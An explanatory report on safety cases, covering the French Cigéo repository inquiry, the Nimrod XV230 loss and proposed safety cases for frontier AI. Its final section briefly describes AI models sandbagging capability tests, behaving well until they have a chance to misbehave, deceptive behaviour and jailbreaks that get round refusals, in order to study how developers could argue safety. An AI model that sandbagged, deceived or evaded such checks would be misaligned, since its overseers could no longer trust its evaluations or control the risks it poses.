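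Some sixty citizens and 28 associations asked the administrative court in Nancy to postpone the inquiry to the autumn. They wanted it to last at least 90 days instead of 45, with additional documents, in-person meetings and consultation of four neighbouring countries. The court refused in May 2026, according to *Déchets radioactifs*, an AFP report on Boursorama. It found that the applicants had not shown extreme urgency and could raise their complaints about the file and the timetable in the inquiry itself. It did not rule on whether those complaints were justified. The commission later asked for more time, and La Gazette France's *Cigéo : l'enquête publique prolongée jusqu'au 16 juillet* reported a two-week extension and two more public meetings. Even with 60 days, from 18 May to 16 July, a citizen would have had to read about 170 pages a day to finish the file.

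A month after the inquiry opened, the Sénat published a report by the parliamentary office for science and technology that described the public debate as "devitalised" and also raised the possibility that the inquiry was premature.

La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo : L'avis favorable de la commission d'enquête* reports 1,528 contributions in favour and 1,548 against, leaving 90 that took neither side. The split is weak evidence of French opinion, because contributors chose to take part and both sides had reason to mobilise their supporters. The commission, which did not have to follow the majority, gave a favourable opinion that became public in September. It called the project's democratic and legal legitimacy "incontestable", a judgement that local and environmental associations dispute.

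The commission attached two reservations to its favourable opinion. It wants reviews of reversibility to go to Parliament every five years, and it wants tighter limits on the pilot phase, with no more than 6,000 packages and a restricted area underground. It also recommended that the taxes going to the municipalities be settled before the government signs the decree, and that work continue on long-term storage as an alternative. The reservations carry more weight than the recommendations because, under French practice, a favourable opinion counts as unfavourable if its reservations are not met.

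The pilot phase matters because it ends with a vote. Under Andra's proposal it starts with the decree, covers construction and testing, and then includes about five years of placing waste. Andra would then report to Parliament, which decides whether Cigéo continues. Anccli notes that no other French nuclear installation faces such a vote after its authorisation. But by then Andra would have built on about a fifth of the final underground area and spent more than 25 years on the project, so Parliament may not feel free to say no. Parliament would also be voting before the most difficult waste had gone in. The high-level waste in the pilot phase gives off little heat, the hotter packages are not due before about 2085, and the bituminous drums also come later. A cap on packages and area limits how much would have to be undone if Parliament said no. ASNR had instead wanted Andra to work out the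 number of packages from the tests it needs to run. The two approaches are compatible only if the tests need fewer than 6,000 packages.

The government still has to draft the decree and consult ASNR and the Conseil d'État, its highest legal adviser. La Gazette France expected this to happen before the presidential election of spring 2027, as opponents fear. World Nuclear News had earlier forecast the decree for late 2027 or early 2028.

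### Two sets of questions

The safety case answers the question of how much radiation people might receive. People who took part in the inquiry, or in ASNR's earlier consultation, asked about that too, and their concerns about seals, fire and bituminous waste match ASNR's own list. Other questions went further:

| Question | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|
| Can later generations take the waste out? | Partly in the case. Andra has studied retrieval and will test it in the pilot phase |
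| Who decides whether to continue? | In the law, which leaves the decision to Parliament |
| How much waste will go in? | The case assumes 50 years of operation for today's reactors. Longer operation and six planned reactors belong to a separate reserve inventory |
| Would long-term storage be better? | Outside the case |
| Who pays if things go wrong? | Outside the case |

The two sets of questions can conflict over reversibility. French law defines it as the ability of each generation to continue the repository or to change course, which includes taking packages out. Global Chance (2024) objects that this holds only while the cells and galleries stay open. Closing them improves long-term safety by removing the need for ventilation and guards, but it also makes retrieval harder. The parliamentary office also described safety and retrievability as principles to weigh against each other. ASNR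 can judge how dangerous a retrieval would be, but how long the country should keep the option open is a political choice.

The state now puts the cost of Cigéo at €33.36 billion, up from €25 billion in 2016. According to Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires*, also from AFP, the inquiry commission approved of making the waste producers pay, but noted that nobody has funded contingencies, retrieval or monitoring after closure. Without money for retrieval, the right to retrieve the waste is less useful.

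At least one question from civil society has changed the safety case. During ASNR's technical dialogue, participants asked what would happen if the country abandoned the repository half-finished, for example after a war or an economic collapse. Andra agreed to study such a scenario, and ASNR expects the result in the ten-year update. The study may show how to close the repository early in an emergency.

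Few people can take part at that level. ASNR's *Recueil des contributions des parties prenantes* (2025) collects comments on the draft opinion from 15 contributors, including Greenpeace, the electricity company EDF and the local committee at Bure. The longest submission, from the environmental federation France Nature Environnement, takes up 23 of the 74 pages. ASNR (2025) intended the consultation partly to help participants prepare for the inquiry, where more than 3,000 others joined them.

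### What persuades people who will not read it

The Nuclear Energy Agency set up a group in 2014 to work out how to explain safety cases to non-specialists. The group's report, *Communication on the Safety Case for a Deep Geological Repository* (2017), acknowledges that safety case documents are likely to be "both massive and unintelligible" to most of the people asked to accept the repository. Eleven specialists from regulators, waste organisations and research bodies wrote it, drawing on their own experience and on a review of earlier projects and documents that used a standard set of 12 questions.

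Much of the report's advice is about how specialists should behave. They should hold a dialogue from the beginning, avoid surprises, acknowledge disagreement among experts and admit what they don't know. If somebody raises a credible scenario that the safety case has missed, they should study it and report back, as Andra has agreed to do for the scenario of an abandoned repository. Regulators and developers should provide accurate information and not be "zealous missionaries". This advice is sometimes at odds with the rest of the report, which also suggests telling a compelling story and expresses the hope that local knowledge will spread acceptance "if warranted", and so gives some support to residents who suspect a sales pitch.

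The group usefully distinguished trust in the process as a whole from trust in particular organisations. Somebody may distrust Andra but accept its repository because ASNR can stop it and Parliament will vote. That is reasonable, and it requires no opinion on how atoms diffuse through clay. Trusting the argument requires some grasp of how the barriers work and why the numbers are plausible. Few people will acquire that for a file of 10,000 pages, and even the inquiry commission relied on the institutions. It concluded that Andra could use the pilot phase, under ASNR's supervision, to resolve the gaps that opponents had found.

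In May 2022, 60 specialists and residents from 16 countries met in Bern, including representatives of the three Swiss regions then under consideration for a repository and of Östhammar, the Swedish host municipality. The organisers wanted to find out how far local people wish to understand a safety case themselves and how far they will rely on an independent review. NEA's *Building Confidence in the Face of Uncertainty* summarises the talks. Allan Hedin of SKB described a main report of about 1,000 pages, a technical summary of 50 pages and simpler accounts of about 10 pages. He said that people at public meetings also form an impression of the speaker, and wonder who is behind the project and whether they can trust that person. Local focus groups that did study SKB's reports generally left the critical review to the regulator.

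Annika Bratt of the Swedish regulator gave an example of openness that may have backfired. The environmental court had asked for a list of every uncertainty in the Forsmark case and how SKB was handling each one. The regulator supplied it, but Bratt thought its length might have made the uncertainty look larger than it was. Such a list could help the court narrow the dispute, while a reader who cannot tell which entries matter will mostly notice how many there are. Bratt was giving her impression, and nobody at the meeting had measured how residents reacted to the list.

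Lucy Bailey, of the British waste organisation, listed three things that shape how people see a risk: how well they understand the system, how far they trust those in charge, and how much control they have. The French inquiry fits her list fairly well. Both of the commission's reservations concern control. They would give Parliament more chances to intervene and keep the first stage small enough to reverse, and a clearer explanation of the claystone would not have addressed either.

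Neither publication contains a survey or an experiment, so neither tested whether traceability raises public trust. Their advice rests on the experience of practitioners, most of whom work for the organisations that want to be trusted. Researchers could test the effect by showing residents the same short summary of a safety case and telling a random half of them that an outside team had traced its main figures back to the original data and reproduced them. If both groups then gave the same answers about the repository, traceability would have no direct effect, at least on people who only hear about it.

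The French record suggests that openness alone does not restore trust. After the 2013 national debate on Cigéo, the commission that organises such debates (CNDP) called urgently for trust to be restored between citizens and the people running the project. Since then, ASNR and its predecessors have published the expert reports and opened the review to associations. CNDP (2026), reporting on the latest round of consultation, credits Andra with reaching a wider public through online groups and workshops, but finds that the 2013 call is still relevant. Andra's own summary, *Bilan des concertations sur la phase industrielle pilote*, makes trust central to the pilot phase. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much distrust there would have been without the published reports.

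Traceability may build public trust indirectly. Hardly anyone in Meuse will trace a corrosion rate back to a laboratory notebook, but France Nature Environnement or the committee at Bure might, and local residents may believe them more readily than they believe Andra. If so, the records matter to the public because they let critics check the safety case, and Andra gains from them only if some critics do so and find nothing wrong.

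## The Nimrod aircraft: a failed safety case and the objections to the method

Nobody alive today will learn whether the safety cases for Forsmark, Onkalo and Cigéo are right about the distant future, but the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, finished in March 2005, proved wrong within eighteen months. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Helmand in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave spent two years investigating the loss for the British defence secretary. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is probably the most thorough account of how a safety case can fail.

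### A fire that the design allowed

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service, in 1969. Its makers created the danger in three steps. Around 1969 they fitted a cross-feed duct, a hot-air pipe for starting the engines, which could reach about 400 degrees. Around 1979 they connected it to an extra air-conditioning unit, so the duct also got hot in flight. Around 1989 they added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. During refuelling, fuel could overflow through a relief valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep through the joints into a bay containing the hot duct.

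Haddon-Cave thought this the most likely cause, and a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that, if he was right, both the valve and the duct worked as their designers intended. To find this hazard, engineers had to consider how working parts could affect each other as well as which parts might break.

The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounted in a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, that a Harrier pilot saw XV230 explode six minutes after the first fire warning.

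### Who wrote it and who signed it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, so that catastrophic hazards would come to light before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's had started in April 2001. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, describes what each organisation did:

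1. BAE Systems, the successor to the firms that had designed and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases. It was supposed to assess every hazard, but it left 40 per cent of them "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by the hot duct, was both.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
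3. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.
4. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task. It failed to read the reports carefully and signed them off too. In the third phase it graded the outstanding hazards itself, and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

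Assessors usually grade a hazard by combining its severity with its likelihood, so even a fatal fire can count as tolerable if they think it unlikely enough. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, reportedly told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that this had been a mistake. The source is a news report copied into a pilots' forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, which is weak evidence, but the account is consistent with the review's.

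Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described the safety case as entirely outsourced. He had recommended that the ministry write its own safety cases in future. That would have brought in people who knew the aircraft, but the ministry's own team had misjudged H73, working from BAE's poor analysis.

### The errors

The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors that bear directly on the fire:

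| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It routinely supplied the extra air conditioning in flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
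| In-service data showed that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
| No mention of overflowing fuel getting back into the fuselage | Crews had already seen this happen during refuelling |

Anyone with the leak records could have checked the fourth claim by division. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would take 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. The rate may have been for a single coupling rather than a whole aircraft. If each aircraft had, say, 300 couplings, the fleet would still have had to fly 100,000 hours a year, or about eleven aircraft flying continuously.

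Haddon-Cave traced this carelessness to a widespread belief among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Long operating experience is useful evidence, and repository designers lack it. But much of the Nimrod's experience came before the refuelling equipment was permanent and before the heavy use over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The record was also less reassuring than people remembered. The crew of an earlier Nimrod, XW666, had ditched it after a fire they could not put out. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another, XV227.

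### Writing to prove that something is safe

Haddon-Cave listed twelve faults common to military safety cases. The most damaging is that people write them to argue that an aircraft is safe and do not examine why its hazards might make it unsafe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critic of the method on similar grounds. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. People who start from that conclusion tend to notice the evidence that supports it, which is called confirmation bias. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod as its example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so.

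Leveson also thinks that the bias spreads to regulators, who adopt the authors' way of thinking and stop acting as adversaries. In a 2014 thread on a specialist mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why, in that case, civil aviation did not suffer badly from it, since American manufacturers' own engineers approve designs on the authorities' behalf. He offered no figures. Investigators criticised this kind of delegation after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, so his example is weaker now than it was then. Another contributor replied that confirmation bias is a human failing and affects every regulatory framework.

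That is true, but the alternatives are less prone to it. If a rule requires a fire suppression system in any bay containing both fuel and a hot pipe, an inspector only has to check whether the bay has one, whereas the author of a safety case chooses which questions to address. But rules only cover hazards that somebody has foreseen, and regulators have often written them only after an accident. Leveson's objection is therefore a good reason to change how people write safety cases, but a less convincing reason to give them up.

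John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York suggested that authors should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should state where control is still inadequate. Haddon-Cave adopted the suggestion and wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases" for this reason. A stricter version would require authors to set out the evidence against each claim and answer it. For H73, they would have had to address the leak records and the burst duct on XV227. The Swedish regulator did something similar for the copper canister when it listed every uncertainty at Forsmark for the environmental court. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism, although Habli has helped to develop the method's notation.

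### Reviewers who see only what the author shows them

A reviewer normally works from documents written by the author, who knows the system better, chooses the evidence and decides how to divide up the hazards. Kelly considers a regime healthy only if somebody has the skill to challenge the claims, and he thinks regulators often lack that skill. On paper, both QinetiQ and the project team provided such a check for the Nimrod.

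Lord Cullen had heard evidence of the same problem in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He began publishing its reports in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case started. A former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An audit that checks only traceability has the same limitation.

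Independent challenge works better when the challenger has information that did not come from the author. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew that the duct ran hot in flight and that couplings leaked, although they were hardly independent of the air force. Few of them had heard of the safety case. According to the Military Aviation Authority, only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, gave full access to it. Repositories have no crews, so such information has to come from outside laboratories and opposition groups. The Finnish regulator's check calculations were a weaker test because they used Posiva's own scenarios.

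### How length hides a weak link

The first problem on Haddon-Cave's list is length. He blamed it partly on consultants who wanted a thick report to justify their invoices. Long safety cases also tended to give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

A long argument can be weak even if every step looks strong. Suppose that a conclusion depends on 50 claims, all of which must be true, and that each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being so. The chance that all of them hold is

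0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

A reader who checks the claims one at a time will find each of the 50 nearly certain, and may not notice that there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one is false. If one claim has only an even chance of being true, the chance that all 50 are true falls to about 31 per cent, even if the other 49 are still nearly certain.

Some specialists therefore want authors to state their confidence in each claim and combine the values, for example with a network of conditional probabilities. Another method is to list the reasons for doubting a claim and count how many the evidence has removed. Both methods can help a reviewer find the claims that matter most, but they would not have helped much with the Nimrod's fire suppression system, because the people supplying the numbers wrongly believed that the aircraft had one.

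Diagrams have the same weakness. Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a chart of boxes that links each claim to its evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen charts several yards long. Kelly, who did much to develop the notation, warned that a box can claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably dealt with and simply refer the reader to the hazard log. The Nimrod's log would have shown that two fifths of the hazards were still open.

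Haddon-Cave recommended short documents that a front-line engineer can understand. A short safety case can still be backed by a detailed record. Cullen had proposed that the safety case should name the methods used and show where to find the details, and SKB already publishes its main report alongside much shorter summaries. But an author told to be brief may leave out the awkward hazards first.

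### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, and the ministry kept both the method and the name. The Military Aviation Authority, the new regulator, was created in April 2010 (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). It later found that many safety cases were still stores of evidence with no clear argument, and it rewrote its guidance. The ministry still commissions safety cases. A lecture announced by HAW Hamburg (2025) covered the equipment part of the safety case for the RAF's new Chinook helicopters, whose basic design is 60 years old.

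The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is weak. The best-known figure comes from the North Sea, where safety cases became compulsory after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Det Norske Veritas that avoiding accidents there saved more than twice what the safety cases cost. The consultants compared actual losses with those the earlier trend would have produced. They had no comparison group, so their estimate also includes the effect of everything else that changed after the disaster, such as the move to a new regulator. Zotov also notes that governments have usually imposed safety cases after a disaster. Losses often fall after an exceptionally bad period anyway, so a comparison that begins there overstates the benefit of whatever was introduced next.

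Disasters are too rare for their frequency to show whether safety cases work. If an industry has one every 20 years on average, its chance of going ten years without one is about 61 per cent. If safety cases halved the rate, the chance would be about 78 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases work.

In a review of Leveson's paper published by the US Chemical Safety Board, Wilkinson argued that North Sea data contradicted her and that she had relied too heavily on the Nimrod. He was right that a failure rate cannot be estimated from one notorious failure. He also acknowledged that she had not set out to prove that safety cases don't work. Sujan and colleagues (2016), in a review of several industries, cited Leveson and the legal scholar Rena Steinzor on the lack of evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. Habli and colleagues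 reached a similar view of safety engineering in general, where it is mostly unknown whether an activity is effective and worth its cost.

Practitioners do report benefits. One contributor to the mailing list described a three-year rail project with 50 staff, in which the safety case helped a changing team keep track of which hazards it had dealt with. The benefit is believable, but this is a single account by someone who worked on the project.

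A controlled experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could plant errors in a safety case and give it to several teams of reviewers. Half the teams, chosen at random, could also inspect the system and talk to its operators. Counting the errors each team found would show how well reviewers catch mistakes, but not whether catching them prevents accidents.

### What tracing could have found

An auditor who followed the links in the Nimrod's safety case back to their sources would have found several problems. The hazards marked "Open" had no completed assessment behind them, as BAE's own reports showed. The leak rate was supposedly based on in-service data, so the auditor could have asked for those data and calculated the rate. The description of the duct was out of date because it left out the extra air-conditioning unit. Comparing the description with the current drawings would have exposed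 this, as would asking for the drawing that showed the fire suppression system.

But tracing a claim leads only to the evidence that the safety case cites. Nothing in the Nimrod safety case led to the hazard of overflowing fuel, because nobody had entered it. Nor had anyone written down the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway as a claim with a reference. An auditor who asked for a reference would have received an accurate list of flying hours. Good records can make a shared belief look sounder than it is, a complaint that a Yucca Mountain scientist made about a colleague's traceable model. The evidence against the Nimrod's safety was in the air force's fault reports, in files that the safety case did not mention.

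## Proposed safety cases for frontier AI and how they compare with nuclear practice

Since 2024, researchers have proposed that developers write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and have often cited nuclear power as a precedent. An auditor could have checked the Nimrod's safety case against the aircraft's drawings, but developers have no equivalent specification of what a large AI model can do, because they discover its abilities after training it.

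### How the idea reached AI policy

By early 2024, lawmakers and researchers were asking AI developers for evidence of safety, but few had explained what that evidence should be. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) cited as an example a Californian bill that called for a "positive safety determination". Their paper, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, published that March, was one of the first detailed proposals. It called for developers to show that a system was unlikely, in its intended setting, to cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars.

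Their method broadly resembles a repository assessment. The developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, which may include millions of running copies of a model, the software around them and the staff who check flagged outputs. It then replaces the vague word "catastrophe" with specific outcomes, such as terrorists using the model to develop a weapon. It also justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that customers will follow the terms of service. Next, it divides the system into smaller parts and estimates how likely each part, on its own, is to cause one of the outcomes. Finally, it does the same for parts acting together.

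Clymer and colleagues mostly advised regulators. They recommended that regulators set lower probability limits for worse outcomes, have auditors keep checking whether a case still holds, and withdraw approval if it doesn't. Regulators should also publish guidelines like those of Britain's nuclear regulator, they wrote, and turn them into fixed standards where possible. Clymer and colleagues had read Haddon-Cave and Leveson, and took the danger of one-sided arguments seriously. They proposed that outside experts write a "risk case" against each system, so that the regulator would hear both sides, as in a trial.

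That October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, asked developers to start writing safety cases for their next models immediately, and to commit not to release later generations until a case had passed internal review. They recommended that companies begin this work when planning a training run, continue it after release, and share the results with governments. They also recommended that governments fund research, help independent reviewers establish themselves, and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future law. They expected early cases to be experimental and warned decision makers not to rely on them yet, but thought developers could only work out the method by writing some.

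The proposals spread quickly. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned them in their safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, which set out expert views for governments, both took their definitions from these two papers.

### The kinds of argument

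Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe by analogy with the reasons a person might not steal a diamond. He may be an infant, in jail, or honest.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions, because it fails at simpler tasks that the harm would require. Clymer and colleagues rated such tests strong on practicality and on the confidence they could give, but weak on scalability, because a model able to do half of the economically valuable mental work in a large country would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. They therefore recommended a margin of safety, which a developer can measure with easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails even those, it has some way to go before it becomes dangerous.

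In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could help cause harm and relies on measures around it, such as monitoring, refusals and limited access. Clymer and colleagues place such arguments in a category they call "control", which also includes arguments that rest on oversight of an untrusted model.

A trustworthiness argument corresponds to the honest robber, and is much harder to support. A model might misbehave badly on rare inputs that testers never try. If one request in ten million has this effect, a developer who tests a million requests has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing it happen, while a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about ten cases daily. Users may also press the model in ways the testers did not, and a sufficiently advanced model might behave well only until it had a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues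 thought ruling this out would probably need fundamental research. For still more capable systems, they suggested a fourth argument, deference, in which people rely on the judgement of an AI adviser they have good reason to trust.

Developers of frontier AI began with inability arguments, which claim that a system is not capable of causing serious harm. Repository programmes have never been able to argue this, because spent fuel is dangerous whatever surrounds it. The cases for Forsmark, Onkalo and Cigéo are all safeguards arguments about canisters, clay and rock.

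### One template, from the top claim to the tests

The best worked example of an inability argument came out in November 2024, when Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Four of the seven contributors worked at the AI Safety Institute and three at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They used the claims-arguments-evidence form and broke the main claim down step by step:

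1. The top claim is that the system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk. It divides into cyber risk, weapons, loss of control and other subjects, and needs a supporting claim that the list is complete and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The template develops only the cyber branch.
2. Cyber risk divides into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones. For novel attacks, the developer has to show that it will watch for them, revise the safety case if they appear, and be able to take the model offline quickly.
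3. Conventional attacks divide into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and a few weeks, looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
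4. Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the developer substitutes proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them.
5. The developer then defends the substitution, with experiments or expert opinion showing that the tasks predict real ability and that the pass mark separates amateurs from apprentices.
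6. The tests run in several ways. People may work on the tasks with the model's help, or the model may work on them alone as an agent, with or without hints.
7. The evidence is the scores, all below the pass mark, with independent reviews to catch mistakes in running or interpreting the tests.
8. A last group of claims covers whether the testers got the best out of the model. They may have used poor prompts or tools, or the model may have deliberately done badly, which specialists call sandbagging.

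Suppose each set contains 40 tasks, and unaided non-experts solve 6 of them on average and apprentices 16. If non-experts with the model's help solve 9, the claim holds. If somebody then writes better software for running the model as an agent and the model solves 17, the claim fails, although the model has not changed. Goemans and colleagues therefore wanted testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brought little gain. They also wanted cautious pass marks, because attackers might have better tools or data than the testers.

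The template also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, testers might choose tasks the model is bad at because their company wants to release the model. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list of risk models may have gaps. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, nobody can take the model offline.

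Some steps rest on assumptions without evidence, such as the claim that poor testing and sandbagging are the only ways to underestimate a model. The template also measures skill but not the number of attacks, so a model that let one expert attack a thousand targets at once could pass. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They also acknowledged that the template treats each claim as either true or false, although in practice a developer would be more confident in some than in others. The calculation with 50 nearly certain claims applies here too, because the conclusion depends on every claim.

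Another weakness is the choice to test only the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks will not help with harder ones. This is plausible for people, who usually learn easy things first, but AI models have often been good at some difficult tasks and bad at some easy ones. A developer would therefore have to show that a model's cybersecurity abilities develop from easy to hard.

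### How the inability premise aged

The template that Goemans and colleagues published assumed a model that could give an amateur little help. Fifteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model it had launched at that level. High and Critical are levels in OpenAI's own safety policy, and both require far more capability than helping a data analyst perform like a junior professional. In August OpenAI could not rule out that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

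As a precaution, OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High. An inability argument fails once the developer can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, even if nobody has demonstrated an attack. The developer carries the burden of proof, as SKB did before the Swedish court, so unclear evidence is enough to defeat the argument.

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that inability arguments were unlikely to remain the main focus, because capabilities would eventually cross the thresholds. They added that the alternatives lacked well-established methods and that the stakes would be higher by then. They did not say when capabilities would cross the thresholds, which took less than two years in cybersecurity.

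For Astra, OpenAI turned to safeguards. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Much of the template is still useful for a safeguards argument, since the developer can run the same kinds of task with the safeguards switched on and check whether skilled testers get past them. But it is harder to show that safeguards will hold. Buhl and colleagues noted that people had repeatedly got round a model's refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick it. Groundwater and sulphide also wear down a repository's barriers, but people attacking a model can search for weaknesses and share what they find.

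### What safety engineers found missing

Specialists who had worked on safety cases for cars, aircraft and hospitals began to respond in 2025. They mostly welcomed the interest in their method but thought AI researchers had adopted only part of it.

#### The system around the model

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025) objected in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the frontier AI work examined a model's capabilities in isolation. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Their example is Google DeepMind's threshold for a model that significantly helps a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. Harm would also require someone with the intention, the materials and access to the model, so the model alone does not have the capability to cause harm. A developer who treats that capability as a property of the model may overlook ways of reducing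 the risk elsewhere.

Their safety case has a module for each level. The ethical module covers who benefits and who bears the risk, and the system module covers the product and its users. Below them are modules for AI models trained for one purpose and for general-purpose models. The claims at each level should be traceable to those above. In one example, a satellite uses a neural network to spot wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the engineers required the satellite service to locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours and detect 95 per cent of the fires in its images. A reader can trace the 95 per cent figure back to the hazard and forward to the tests of the network.

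The method works well for the satellite because the satellite performs a single task. For general-purpose models, the York group relies on capability tests, outside audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and refers to templates drafted by others. The module that frontier developers most need is therefore the least developed.

#### Templates for systems that change

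In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (January 2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried to supply reusable parts for AI safety cases. They sorted the claims, arguments and evidence in existing cases into types and combined them in four patterns, each for a problem that they think older methods handle badly. The problems are abilities that developers discover only by testing, the lack of a correct answer to measure against, frequent updates, and decisions that depend on a threshold.

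Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Nobody can say for certain which bid was best, so a developer cannot simply count the system's errors. The developer can instead argue that the system is no worse than the process it replaces. But Lee and colleagues point out that nobody ever formally certified the old process. If human evaluators have always favoured large firms, a system that does so equally often would meet this standard.

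Proposals for AI safety cases also describe software that would automatically import test results into the safety case, check it for consistency and keep every version in a register. At Yucca Mountain, somebody made up installation dates, and such a record would have removed the temptation to do so. It would not have explained why the team narrowed the input ranges, because a person has to write down the reason.

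#### Safety from the start of development

Feakins, Habli and Morgan made the sharpest criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Their main complaint is that AI authors treat the safety case as a way to decide whether to release a model. In established practice, engineers start the safety case with the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its designers made throughout development, and the birdstrike tests at the end are only one part of the argument. The AI papers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it.

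They made several narrower points:

- In the cyber template, evidence directly supports the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. This matters because evidence of monitoring shows that a developer would notice an attack, which is different from there being no risk of one.
- Clymer and colleagues want to turn safety cases into fixed standards, although regulators adopted them to avoid rigid rules.
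- The British defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, which Haddon-Cave had meant to replace safety cases and not to accompany them.
- AI authors have not agreed which hazards count. If a model pursues the wrong goal, Feakins and colleagues ask, does that become a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars?

The objection to risk cases is weaker than the others. The ministry rejected a new name and emphasis for a document that the same people would write. Clymer and colleagues used "risk case" for a second document by a different author, and the ministry's decision is little evidence of whether that would work. Their proposal is closer to what happened in Sweden, where opponents of the repository brought their own experts before a court.

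Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative safety case that follows two hazards, weapons assistance and deceptive behaviour, through development, release and later use. For weapons, the developer would first identify the source of the hazard, which is information in the training data that it cannot completely remove. It would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further measures because that training is imperfect, and record who accepts the remaining risk. This shows what the developer did and in what order, but the sketch includes no calculation of how large the remaining risk is.

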